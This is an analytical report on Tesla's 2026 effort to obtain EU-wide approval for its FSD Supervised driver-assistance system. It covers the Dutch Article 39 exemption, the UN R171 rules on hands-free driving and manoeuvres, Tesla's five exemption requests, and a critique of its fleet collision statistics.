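# Tesla's 2026 effort to win European Union approval for FSD Supervised

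## What FSD Supervised is and who approves cars in Europe

FSD Supervised, short for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates the car while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the trip. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system its first approval in Europe, initially valid only in the Netherlands. Tesla had said in March that it anticipated possible approval across the European Union during the summer, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. Later in April its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected an EU review in May but conceded that the company was "somewhat at the mercy of the regulators", as Tesla North's *Tesla Prepares for European FSD Expansion* (2026) recorded. As of 6 December 2026 there was still no EU-wide decision.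 Close to a dozen countries had by then allowed the system on their roads, and an EU-wide vote was possible on 15 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters story of 4 December, gives that date as settled, but *Q&amp;A* (2026), published three days earlier by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), gives it only as "possibly". The European Commission had confirmed that the system needed further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, as Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

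Tesla has sold the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving since October, after Germany called the old name misleading, but still calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Most of the documents in the case use the older name.

### What the car does and what the driver must do

The driver enters a destination and switches the system on. The car then follows the route, stops at traffic lights, changes lanes and reacts to cyclists, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla’s FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026), published at the launch. Tesla's *Article 39*, the online dashboard of evidence that the company published to support its application, also lists keeping to the centre of the lane, joining and leaving motorways, turning at junctions, driving through roundabouts, and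 moving over slightly to leave room for an obstacle. The Dutch approval covers both motorways and city streets, which makes it broader than earlier European approvals. BMW and Ford already had permission for hands-off motorway driving, with automated lane changes in BMW's case, but neither permission extends to town centres.

Eight cameras give the car a view in every direction, and a computer with a Tesla-designed chip turns the images into steering, braking and acceleration. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help the car locate itself. Reuters noted that most other companies working on self-driving combine several kinds of sensor to track the surroundings, whereas Tesla relies mainly on cameras and AI. A neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules one by one, does the driving. It is trained on recordings of human driving and produces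 a path that resembles what a good driver would have done in a similar scene. Tesla gives this design as one reason the system fits badly with existing European rules.

Less is documented about which cars can run the European version. BASENOR's *FSD in Europe*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, says the approval covers only cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4 (also called AI4), and not those with the older Hardware 3. Ad Hoc News also tied the approval to Hardware 4, and to software version 2026.3.6. Neither is a strong source, and RDW did not mention the computer in its public explanations of April and June. The limit fits Tesla's practice elsewhere. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a filing to investors, describes a separate, lighter version of the software for the older computer, which the company had begun to deliver in the United States and South Korea. If the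 limit is right, Reuters's April figure of about 100,000 eligible Model 3 and Model Y cars in the Netherlands was probably too high, because it appears to count those models regardless of their computer. By mid-June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had the system, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

Drivers may take their hands off the steering wheel, but their hands must be free to take it back at once, and they must keep their eyes on the road. RDW gives reading a newspaper as an example of what is not allowed. A cabin camera and a sensor for force on the steering wheel monitor the driver. When they indicate that the driver's attention has drifted, the car gives warnings, and the driver has to show that they are attentive again. A driver who repeatedly fails to do so temporarily loses the use of the system. Tesla describes the last stage as an instruction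 to take over immediately, after which the car slows under control to a complete stop if nobody responds.

### Level 2 and why RDW says the car is not self-driving

The J3016 standard, from the American engineering society SAE, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system. The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the car and the human, not how well the car drives, so a Level 2 car does not necessarily drive worse than a Level 3 car. At Level 2, the car controls its own speed and direction for sustained periods while the human watches for hazards throughout. At Level 3, the car also watches for hazards under set conditions, but the human must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, no human needs to stand by within the area where the system operates.

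To make this point, Tesla relies on the standard's statements that the level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and that the levels imply no ranking in merit or sophistication. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, for example, has a higher level than Tesla's system. In Germany it has allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but only on mapped motorways, in clear weather and below a speed cap, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). Tesla's system works on far more kinds of road and at a far wider range of speeds, but its driver may never look away.

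The division of labour between car and driver is not quite clean, though. A Level 2 car does some of what the standard calls "object and event detection and response", which means spotting things on and around the road and reacting to them. It could not stop at a red light otherwise. But the driver is responsible for completing the task, so if the car misses a cyclist and the driver doesn't step in, that failure is the driver's. Tesla concludes that assessing the car's manoeuvres alone would miss the point, because safety comes from the combination of the car, the warnings, the driver's training and the driver's readiness to intervene. This argument shapes its whole application. It is a correct account of Level 2, but it also means that the case for the system depends heavily on whether people keep watching a car that seldom requires them to intervene.

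RDW says the car is "not self-driving" on the basis of the same division. It does not dispute that the system can take over many driving tasks, but it argues that the system only assists the driver, who remains responsible, must always remain in control and must keep taking part in traffic. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* contrasted this with the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, was preparing to launch in London. Those taxis are Level 4, with no human driver on hand, and raise different legal questions from the one before the EU.

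### Approval before sale

In the EU, a carmaker needs a type-approval before it can put a new model or system on the road. This is a certificate from a public authority stating that a type of vehicle or component meets the legal requirements. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own product, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks vehicles that are already in use.

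In the United States, Tesla can put a car on the road before it has answered regulators' questions about the car's safety certification. It began operating the Cybercab, a car built for its robotaxi service, in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car against federal safety standards, with answers due on 30 October, according to Su Yang (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent News report on Tesla's third-quarter results. In Europe, Tesla would have had to answer those questions before putting the car into service. Tesla can also send software updates to American cars without asking a regulator beforehand, while regulators examined the European version of FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half before the first Dutch customer could download it.

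RDW warns that cars in Europe and the United States run different software versions, and that versions and functions "are therefore not comparable one-to-one". It also wrote, with "NOT" in capitals, that the American FSD Supervised is not comparable to the European one. Reuters pointed out that RDW did not explain the differences. Electrek quotes RDW as saying the European software "differs substantially" from the American, but that phrase does not appear in RDW's April explanation. The published wording is narrower, since two versions may not be comparable one-to-one even if the differences are small.

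The warning complicates the arguments of both Tesla and its critics. Critics of the Dutch approval cite the consumer lawsuits and federal investigations that the system faces in the United States after crashes and reports of traffic violations. Much of the mileage in Tesla's own safety argument also comes from North America. If the software is not comparable, both kinds of evidence are less relevant to the European cars than they seem.

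### The bodies involved

RDW is the Dutch authority among the national bodies that issue type-approvals under common EU law. It grants about 50,000 a year for complete vehicles and for parts, which include driver-assistance systems. For FSD Supervised, RDW also monitors the cars now in use, with Tesla reporting every month instead of the usual once a year, and applies for permission across the EU.

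Each of the other member states has its own approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). An ordinary EU type-approval is valid in every member state, but RDW's approval of FSD Supervised is not. Parts of the system conflict with the technical rules, so RDW used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which allows the approval of new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. Such an approval is provisional and valid only in the country that issued it until the EU decides. In the meantime, any other member state may accept it in writing for its own territory.

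The European Commission, the EU's executive, receives RDW's application and drafts the decision. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles (TCMV). No vote was due when the committee met in early May, as the national authorities were to study RDW's information first, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). The TCMV meets behind closed doors. The road-safety group ETSC objected in an open letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that outsiders have "no formal opportunity" to ask questions or state a position. Closed meetings are not unusual for a technical committee, but ETSC argues that this vote would in effect settle EU policy on hands-off driving in towns and on rural roads.

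The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, writes vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply. One of them, UN Regulation No 171 (R171), is the technical rule for "driver control assistance systems", the regulatory name for systems such as Tesla's. The forum does not rule on individual cars and has no vote on Tesla's.

Four things are easy to confuse: the provisional Dutch approval, another country's acceptance of it, a government's statement of how it will vote, and authorisation for the whole EU. By early December, France had only said how it would vote. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour and that Tesla could deploy the system in France if the EU vote succeeded. France's vote in the committee would not authorise deployment there by itself.

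### What Tesla stands to gain

According to Reuters, much of Tesla's stock-market value, about $1 trillion in April, rests on Musk's bet that self-driving software and robotaxis will become a major source of revenue. Tesla also hoped the software would help sell cars. Its European sales had slowed, and Reuters attributed the slowdown to an ageing range of models and Musk's far-right political rhetoric. In February, sales there rose for the first time in more than a year.

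Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company began to move FSD Supervised to subscription only, and that the Dutch approval "clears the path for potential approval in other EU countries". Tesla counted 1.28 million active subscriptions at the end of March, 1.48 million at the end of June and 1.74 million at the end of September. These figures include customers who paid once, up front, but exclude free trials. The growth matters more because Tesla is losing an older source of income, the regulatory credits that other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules. In the third quarter, income from credits fell 73% from a year earlier, to $113 million, and net profit fell 43%.

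Europe still accounts for a small share of FSD Supervised users. According to Su Yang, Tesla reported in October that it had more than 100,000 users in nine EU countries and that over 160 million kilometres had been driven there since the Dutch approval. If Tesla counts these users the same way it counts subscriptions, they make up about one in seventeen of the worldwide total. In North America, more than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in the third quarter came with a subscription.

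It is harder to tell whether approval increases car sales. In July, Tesla wrote of "elevated interest in our vehicles in markets with FSD approval" but gave no figures. The same filing names several countries with record deliveries in the second quarter, three of them in the EU: Portugal, Slovenia and Lithuania. Of these three, only Lithuania was among the five countries where Tesla then reported approval. This gives the claim little support, but it does not disprove it, since the list may be incomplete and the system had been available for a few weeks at best in most of the five. The larger test is still to come, because most of the countries that have allowed the system are small, as Claims Journal noted, and Tesla cannot sell it in France, one of the EU's most populous countries, until the committee votes.

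## The rule the system breaks and the exemptions Tesla requested

The original version of R171, the UN rule for driver-assistance systems, took effect on 22 September 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union published its text as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). An EU regulation brought it into the bloc's general vehicle-safety law from 1 September 2025, according to *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025), a legal bulletin from the certification company NQA.

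The countries that apply R171 have amended it twice since 2024. Tesla measured FSD Supervised against the "01 series of amendments", which it calls R171.01. That version became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country objected (United Nations, 2025). Its wording comes from the *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the world forum for vehicle rules. The forum made some changes to the proposal before adopting it, so the final text may differ in places.

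### Hands, eyes and manoeuvres

Much of R171 concerns how the car should check that the driver is still supervising. Its introduction explains that the better a system works, the more its driver tends to trust it and the less closely the driver watches. R171 also acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so a camera can establish that a driver is facing the road but not that the driver is thinking about it.

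The simplest check is the hands-on request, a warning for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the car must show it when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for more than 5 seconds, or up to 10 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the hands stay off, the car must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, and begin bringing itself to a safe stop at most 10 seconds after that. A driver who watches the road but never touches the wheel therefore has about half a minute before the car begins to stop. Drivers who look away get an eyes-on request within 5 seconds. It grows stronger within 3 more seconds, and an instruction to take the wheel follows at most 5 seconds later.

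R171 also regulates manoeuvres, which it defines as any change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or its direction of travel. Examples include changing lanes, turning at junctions, driving through roundabouts, moving around a parked van and pulling out of a parking space. A manoeuvre can start in one of three ways. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands it. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes it and waits for the driver to agree. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the driver rejects it.

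These definitions matter because R171 allows assisted driving in towns. Under the 01 series, a car may turn left at a city crossroads only if the driver has confirmed the turn and is holding the wheel. FSD Supervised does not meet these conditions because it decides on turns by itself and lets the driver keep their hands off the wheel while it makes them.

### How the amendments loosened the rule

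| Version of R171 | Binding from | Hands off the wheel | Manoeuvres the car starts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 September 2024 | Not allowed | No detailed rules yet |
| 01 series | 26 September 2025 | On motorways, up to 130 km/h | On motorways, but only while the car still requires hands on the wheel |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026; probably binding around the turn of the year | On motorways | Hands off on motorways, hands on elsewhere |

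The original version had only the word "Reserved" in place of the rules for hands-off driving and most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres. The 01 series added them. Paragraph 5.3.7.2.4.10 lets the car start a manoeuvre only on a "highway" and only if "it is not withholding HORs" (hands-on requests). On a motorway, then, a driver can have hands-free driving or a car that initiates lane changes, but not both at the same time. "Highway" means a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so a fast rural road with only a painted centre line does not qualify.

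The 01 series allows hands-free driving but requires stricter monitoring of the driver's gaze. Up to 60 km/h, the eyes-on request must still come within 5 seconds of the driver looking away, but above that speed the limit falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. At 100 km/h the limit is about 4.1 seconds, during which the car travels about 115 metres. The car must also respond to a gaze that hasn't moved for a long time. A driver who ignores the warnings too often loses access to the system for at least 30 minutes.

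The 02 series goes further, allowing system-initiated manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC opposed the change, arguing that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention and that looking ahead does not guarantee readiness to act. The introduction to R171 already accepts the second point, so the dispute is over how much weight to give it.

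Some governments also had doubts when the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft in January 2026, according to report excerpts in *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough before countries amended them again, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and does not repair safety defects in the previous one. That may be true, but it does not show that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft anyway, and the countries that apply the rule adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs'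 *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

The 02 series was not yet law when RDW approved Tesla's system in April. If it follows the 01 series' timetable, with notification a few weeks after the vote and then six months for objections, it will become binding around the turn of the year.

Even then it would cover only part of what FSD Supervised does. The new text would allow a Tesla to change lanes by itself on a motorway while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver would have to hold the wheel while the car turned through a town. ETSC's summary mentions no change to the rules on inattentive drivers, cornering or speed, so Tesla would probably still need exemptions from those. A separate amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), defines a "highway-like road" for the 01 series, but this would help Tesla little because few city streets come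 close to meeting the definition. Such a road needs at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and a physical barrier between directions, and it may not have junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level.

### Hands-free manoeuvres on motorways and on other roads

Tesla made five exemption requests. Request 1 would allow the system to start manoeuvres itself on motorways while withholding hands-on requests, "provided visual monitoring of the driver is possible". Request 2 would allow the same on all other roads.

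Suppose a Tesla travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with the driver's hands in their lap, catches up with a lorry doing 85. Under the 01 series, the car may slow down and follow the lorry, or propose to overtake and wait for the driver to agree. FSD Supervised signals and pulls out without waiting for agreement, which the 01 series prohibits. The exemption is modest, because it removes only one confirmation by a driver who is already allowed to have their hands off the wheel. The 02 series lets every manufacturer omit that confirmation.

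Request 2 is much larger. If the same car is about to turn right across a cycle path in a Dutch town, the 01 series does not allow it to start the turn on its own initiative, because the road is not a motorway. The car must also prompt the driver to hold the wheel within 5 to 10 seconds of the driver letting go. FSD Supervised signals, yields to cyclists and turns while the driver watches with their hands off the wheel. No version of R171, including the 02 series, allows system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-free driving together off the motorway.

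Tesla complains that rules of this kind "limit usability and comfort in ways that prevent adoption" of a system that makes roads safer. If drivers find the warnings tiresome, they will switch the system off and lose whatever safety it offers. A trip across a city might involve a dozen turns and several lane changes, and confirming nearly all of them would be a nuisance, although R171 lets the car treat a closely connected series as a single manoeuvre.

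The argument has two weak points. It assumes that the system is safer than the driver it relieves, which the application has to prove. It also treats confirmation as only an inconvenience, although confirming checks that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Losing that check is less dangerous on a motorway, where everybody is moving in the same direction and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. In town, a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, and a driver who first has to move their hands to the wheel may not have time to correct a bad turn. To offset the risk, Tesla relies on the cabin camera, which has to be able to see the driver before either exemption applies.

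### Manoeuvres during a warning to the driver

In Request 3, Tesla asked that the car be allowed to begin a manoeuvre regardless of the driver's detected state or any warning before or at the start of the manoeuvre. Under the 01 series, a car may not begin a manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is disengaged or while it is showing a warning about inattention. It may not begin one on its own initiative if it gave an eyes-on request in the previous 7 seconds. It must also have detected that the driver looked in the appropriate direction beforehand.

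For example, a car might be travelling at 100 km/h in a motorway lane that ends in 200 metres. The driver has been looking at a phone and looks up when the car gives an eyes-on request. Under R171 the car must then wait 7 seconds before it can change lanes by itself, and in that time it travels 194 metres, almost to the end of the lane. It could slow down or ask the driver to take over, whereas FSD Supervised can merge at once.

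Tesla gives no separate reason for this request in its summary. It does complain in general that R171 stops the system from taking "intuitive and safe actions" that it learned from its training data. Judging from the example, Tesla may mean that a late merge or a sudden stop can be more dangerous than an early merge with an inattentive driver. This argument has some merit. R171 already allows for a driver losing attention halfway through a manoeuvre, and it lets the manufacturer choose whether the car should then complete the manoeuvre, stop or do something else, but it does not let the car start a new one.

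Even so, this request is the hardest to reconcile with Tesla's argument that safety comes from car and driver together. It allows the car to begin a turn or a lane change when it has detected that the driver may not be ready. An exemption limited to lanes that end, or to other cases where waiting creates a danger, would have covered the situation above, but the request as Tesla summarised it has no such limit. Tesla's figures on how rarely a warning comes before a lane change help show how often the problem arises, but not how serious it is when it does.

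### Cornering

Request 4 concerns lateral acceleration, the sideways push that people feel in a bend. Paragraph 5.3.7.1.2 requires the car to stay within its lane markings up to a value that the manufacturer chooses, which may not exceed 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) for cars and vans. A later paragraph treats this figure as a limit on how hard the system may corner, and Tesla asked to exceed it.

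The acceleration in a bend equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve. On a small roundabout where the car follows a curve with a 20-metre radius, it reaches the 3 m/s² limit at about 28 km/h. A driver who takes the same roundabout at 32 km/h reaches nearly 4 m/s², which is brisk but hardly reckless. A car that obeys the limit has to slow down a little more, which may annoy the driver behind.

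R171 already has an exception for such cases, and it lists "not disturb traffic flow" as a possible reason to use it. The original version allows more than 3 m/s² if the car shows the driver what is coming, no inattention warning is active, the car remains controllable and it is not exceeding the speed limit. The 01 series adds that the driver must not have their hands off the wheel, which is probably what excludes FSD Supervised from the exception in ordinary use. Request 4 is thus largely a consequence of hands-free driving, since a Tesla whose driver held the wheel could often corner just as hard under the existing exception.

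The exemption also looks narrow, because Tesla named only paragraph 5.3.7.1.2, and a separate rule in R171 is that the system should avoid more than 3.5 m/s² in total during a lane change. Tesla also argues from its own data that the system seldom reaches 3 m/s². If that is right, the exemption makes little difference to safety, but Tesla would also lose little by having the system slow down for the few bends where it would reach that level.

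### Speed

In Request 5, Tesla asked that the system be allowed "in certain cases" to raise its own maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it has detected.

R171 forbids the car to speed by default, but the driver may set a maximum above the speed limit by hand, within the range for which the manufacturer designed the system and up to the highest limit in force anywhere in the country. The car has to work out the speed limit, display it and signal to the driver when it is going faster. When the limit drops below the current maximum, the car has to adopt the new limit, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change first. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 also forbids a speed offset, a standing instruction to drive, say, 10 km/h over whatever the sign shows, so the driver has to choose to exceed the limit each time.

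If a motorway's speed limit falls from 100 to 80 km/h but traffic continues at 95, a car that follows R171 slows to 80 unless its driver intervenes, and lorries close up behind it. FSD Supervised may keep pace with the other cars. Tesla argues that the appropriate speed depends on the traffic. R171 gives this some support because it calls for systems to avoid disrupting traffic flow, though "in an appropriate safety-oriented way".

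The traffic flow in this example, however, consists of people breaking the limit, and the more cars follow it automatically, the less likely it is to slow down. Tesla's wording also does not limit the exemption to motorways, where a difference in speed is most dangerous to the slower car. On a 30 km/h street, the people most at risk are outside the cars, and keeping up with traffic at 40 does not make them safer. R171's introduction also states that a system that starts its own manoeuvres should be designed to follow national traffic rules. Tesla later cut the speed offset after objections, and this was one of the easier points for it to concede.

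### Does the neural network need these exemptions?

Before its five requests, Tesla gives a more fundamental reason for the conflict. The neural network that drives the car chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The software weighs many possible paths and picks one. No engineer wrote a line of code telling the car to change lanes when a gap exceeds a certain number of metres, so nobody can point to a line that guarantees compliance with a given paragraph of the regulations.

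This is a fair description of a problem in certifying learned software, but it explains few of the five conflicts.

Withholding hands-on requests is a product choice. The warning depends on cabin sensors and a timer, and a car driven by a neural network can show it as easily as any other. Manoeuvring during a warning is also a choice. Tesla says the car slows to a stop when a driver ignores the last instruction to take over, so the company can already make the car's behaviour depend on the driver's state. Speed is a setting as well. In its request, Tesla refers to adjusting "the maximum speed", and it could hardly have cut the offset later if training had fixed the speed.

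Starting manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation is less clear-cut. A network that plans a continuous path does not naturally produce a separate lane change for the driver to approve, and making it wait for approval at every junction might make it drive worse. But delaying a planned turn until the driver agrees is an engineering task, and Tesla does not argue that it is impossible. Tesla objects that such restrictions reduce what the car can do and make people less willing to use it.

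Cornering comes closest to a real conflict. A network trained on human driving will sometimes take a bend the way people do, and a device that cut the steering mid-bend would make the car run wide. But the car could slow down before the bend, and R171 already requires it to be able to adapt its speed to the curve.

R171 is also less deterministic than Tesla suggests. Its introduction calls the rule "technologically neutral" and distinguishes between levels of obligation. The text uses "shall" where a system must always comply, "shall aim to" where outside conditions may prevent a perfect result, and "shall be designed to" where inspectors can judge the design more easily than the performance. Many of the rules on right of way and signs use the softer forms, and a probabilistic system can satisfy a requirement to aim for a result.

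Learned software probably does make the rule's documentation requirements harder to meet. R171 requires the manufacturer to explain in which traffic situations the system may start manoeuvres, which is easier for a system with a list of conditions than for one trained on millions of examples. Yet Tesla did not request an exemption from this duty, or from any other rule about how a manufacturer builds or documents its software. All five of its requests concern what the car does on the road and what it requires of the driver.

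### The way in through Article 39

The argument about the network still had a legal purpose, because a manufacturer applying under Article 39 has to explain why its technology conflicts with the rules. Paragraph 1 lets a manufacturer apply for EU type-approval of a vehicle or system that uses new technologies or new concepts "incompatible with one or more regulatory acts" on the EU's list. Because the article also covers new concepts, it matters less whether the neural network really causes the conflict. Hands-free driving in towns could count as a new concept even with conventional software.

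Paragraph 2 sets three conditions. The manufacturer must state why the new technology or concept makes the system incompatible with the rules. It must describe the consequences for safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" and environmental protection. It must also present test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence. If an application meets all three conditions, the authority "shall" grant the approval, subject to authorisation by the European Commission.

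Most of the dispute over Tesla's evidence is about what the new system must be "equivalent" to. The text compares it with the protection "provided by the requirements in respect of which an exemption is sought". Read literally, the benchmark for Request 2 is a car that prompts the driver to keep their hands on the wheel and waits for them to confirm each turn, not a car without any assistance. Tesla's studies mostly compare FSD Supervised with manually driven Teslas, so they could show that the system is safer than an ordinary driver without showing that it is as safe as an assistance system that complies with R171.

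The article's wording ties the comparison to the particular requirements waived. Tesla seems to accept this to some degree, since it assigned separate evidence to each of its five requests. It could still argue that the requirement is meant to keep traffic safe, and that a system with fewer crashes overall satisfies that purpose even if it is weaker on one point. The article does not specify whether a gain in one area may offset a loss in another.

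Paragraph 4 is the basis for the provisional Dutch approval. Under it, an authority "may" grant provisional approval, so RDW could have waited for the EU. The authority must send without delay a file with its reasons, the safety description and the test results to the Commission and the other member states. The heading of the certificate must show that the approval is provisional and where it applies.

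Under paragraph 5, the only condition for another country to accept the approval is that it notify the granting authority in writing. It need not repeat the tests or wait for a vote, so a willing government can accept quickly. The number of accepting countries therefore does not show how many examined the system independently.

Reports that the Netherlands approved the system "under R171" are therefore at most partly right. R171 still applies to everything Tesla did not ask to change, including the force a driver needs to override the steering and the duty to monitor the driver's gaze. But a system that complied with all of R171 would have needed no exemption and no vote. RDW found that FSD Supervised is at least as safe where it departs from R171, not that it meets the rule.

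### Ford and BMW

RDW presents the approval as part of a series that includes Ford's and BMW's approvals for hands-off motorway driving. Ford obtained approval for its BlueCruise system through Article 39. RDW does not state the legal basis for BMW's approval. Under the 01 series, BMW's combination of hands-free driving and automated lane changes can be lawful without an exemption, provided the driver commands or confirms the lane change.

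Ford's case is the better precedent for the procedure. It shows that authorities had used Article 39 for hands-free driving before Tesla's request. The rule now also allows what Ford needed an exemption to do, since the 01 series permits hands-free driving on motorways in general. Tesla can hope for a similar change, and the 02 series is already making it for motorways.

The two approvals are weak precedents for safety in towns because both are confined to motorways. Ford needed permission for drivers to take their hands off the wheel there. Tesla asked for that, for turns and lane changes that the driver has not confirmed, and for both on every other kind of road. It also asked for the car to be allowed to start these manoeuvres during a warning and to drive above the speed limit. The precedents give real support to only one of Tesla's five requests, the one for motorways.

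## The safety evidence Tesla submitted

Precedent offered little help, so Tesla had to rely mostly on data to show that FSD Supervised is as safe as Article 39 demands. Its online dashboard contains eight studies. Tesla said it shared the dashboard with member-state regulators in April, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation from October. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had published the full dashboard.

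### Comparison groups and collision counts

Tesla sorts driving into three groups. The first is driving with FSD Supervised on Hardware 4, the configuration Tesla says it wants to launch in Europe. This supports reports that older cars are excluded. The second is manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The third is manual driving in Teslas without them, mainly early Model S and Model X cars.

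Tesla treats the third group as a stand-in for the average car on the road, which is more than 12 years old on both continents. This comparison gives the most favorable results, up to 90% fewer major collisions, but the difference reflects the limitations of old cars as much as the new software. The second group is a more useful comparison because those cars also brake in an emergency and warn their drivers. Neither group consists of cars using another driver-assistance system, so none of the eight studies makes the comparison that Article 39, read literally, requires.

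The studies also divide roads into four classes. Highways are motorways, and arterials are other major through roads with few stops. Urban collectors carry slow, mixed traffic within a town. Local access roads are residential and service streets, typically with speeds under 30 km/h.

Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and as minor if nothing deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It took both definitions from a US federal regulation on crash recorders.

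Under these definitions, most collisions with pedestrians would not count. If a car weighing 1,900 kg hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car loses only about 2 km/h, and its airbags will usually not deploy. Hitting a cyclist slows the car only slightly more. Tesla's collision rates therefore mostly measure crashes with other vehicles and solid objects. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Request 2, which covers city streets.

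Tesla attributes a collision to FSD Supervised if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. This includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. But if the system puts the car in a bad position and the driver spends eight seconds trying to recover before crashing, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Reuters (2026) pointed out in a May investigation of Tesla's safety claims that the US government requires carmakers to report crashes that occur up to 30 seconds after an assistance system switches off.

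The main statistic is the incidence rate ratio (IRR), one group's event rate divided by another's. On North American highways between January and October 2025, cars using FSD Supervised had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. The IRR is therefore 0.55, meaning the rate with the system was 45% lower. Tesla gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.66, which makes it very unlikely that chance alone produced the difference.

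### Fleet collision rates

Study 5, on collisions across the customer fleet, is the core of the application. The mileage comes from Study 1, which reports about 1.9 billion miles driven with FSD Supervised in North America in those ten months, more than 700 million of them on non-highway roads.

| Road class | Major collisions per million miles, FSD Supervised, North America | Manual with active safety, North America | IRR | Manual with active safety, Europe | IRR |
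|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.96 |

In North America, the system's rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the road. Its rate of minor collisions was 48% to 59% lower.

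Tesla was right to separate its results by road type. Highways have the fewest crashes per mile, and they account for 63% of miles driven with FSD Supervised but 46% of miles driven manually. If Tesla had pooled all roads, the system would have appeared to go 2.5 times as far between major collisions as a manually driven Tesla. With the same mix of roads for both, it goes about twice as far.

The same problem probably persists within each class of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving complexity, and that drivers may decide when to use the system based on these conditions. Researchers told Reuters that motorists often avoid using assistance systems in complicated traffic where the technology feels unsafe to them. Tesla calls its results "observational associations", not estimates of cause and effect.

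This effect could be large. Suppose half the crashes on a class of road happen in the hardest tenth of the miles, and drivers always switch the system off there. A system exactly as safe as its driver would then have a crash rate 44% lower than the average for manual driving. Real drivers are surely less consistent, and selection would have to be extreme to explain the 69% reduction on arterials. But it could explain a good part of the smaller reductions, and nobody can tell from the dashboard how much.

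The two groups also differ in their cars and drivers. The FSD Supervised group contains only Hardware 4 cars, while the manual group in Study 5 appears to include every Tesla with active safety features, whatever its age. Drivers who pay for the system may not drive like those who don't.

The system has a smaller advantage over Tesla drivers in Europe, who have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile than those in North America. The advantage disappears on highways and nearly disappears on local roads. On the mix of roads where North Americans use the system, European drivers would have had about 0.23 major collisions per million miles, compared with the system's 0.20. In its summary of the study, Tesla describes the system as better than European manual driving on every point estimate, which is wrong for major collisions on highways. The system's rate of minor collisions is 13% to 29%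 lower than that of European drivers on all four classes of road.

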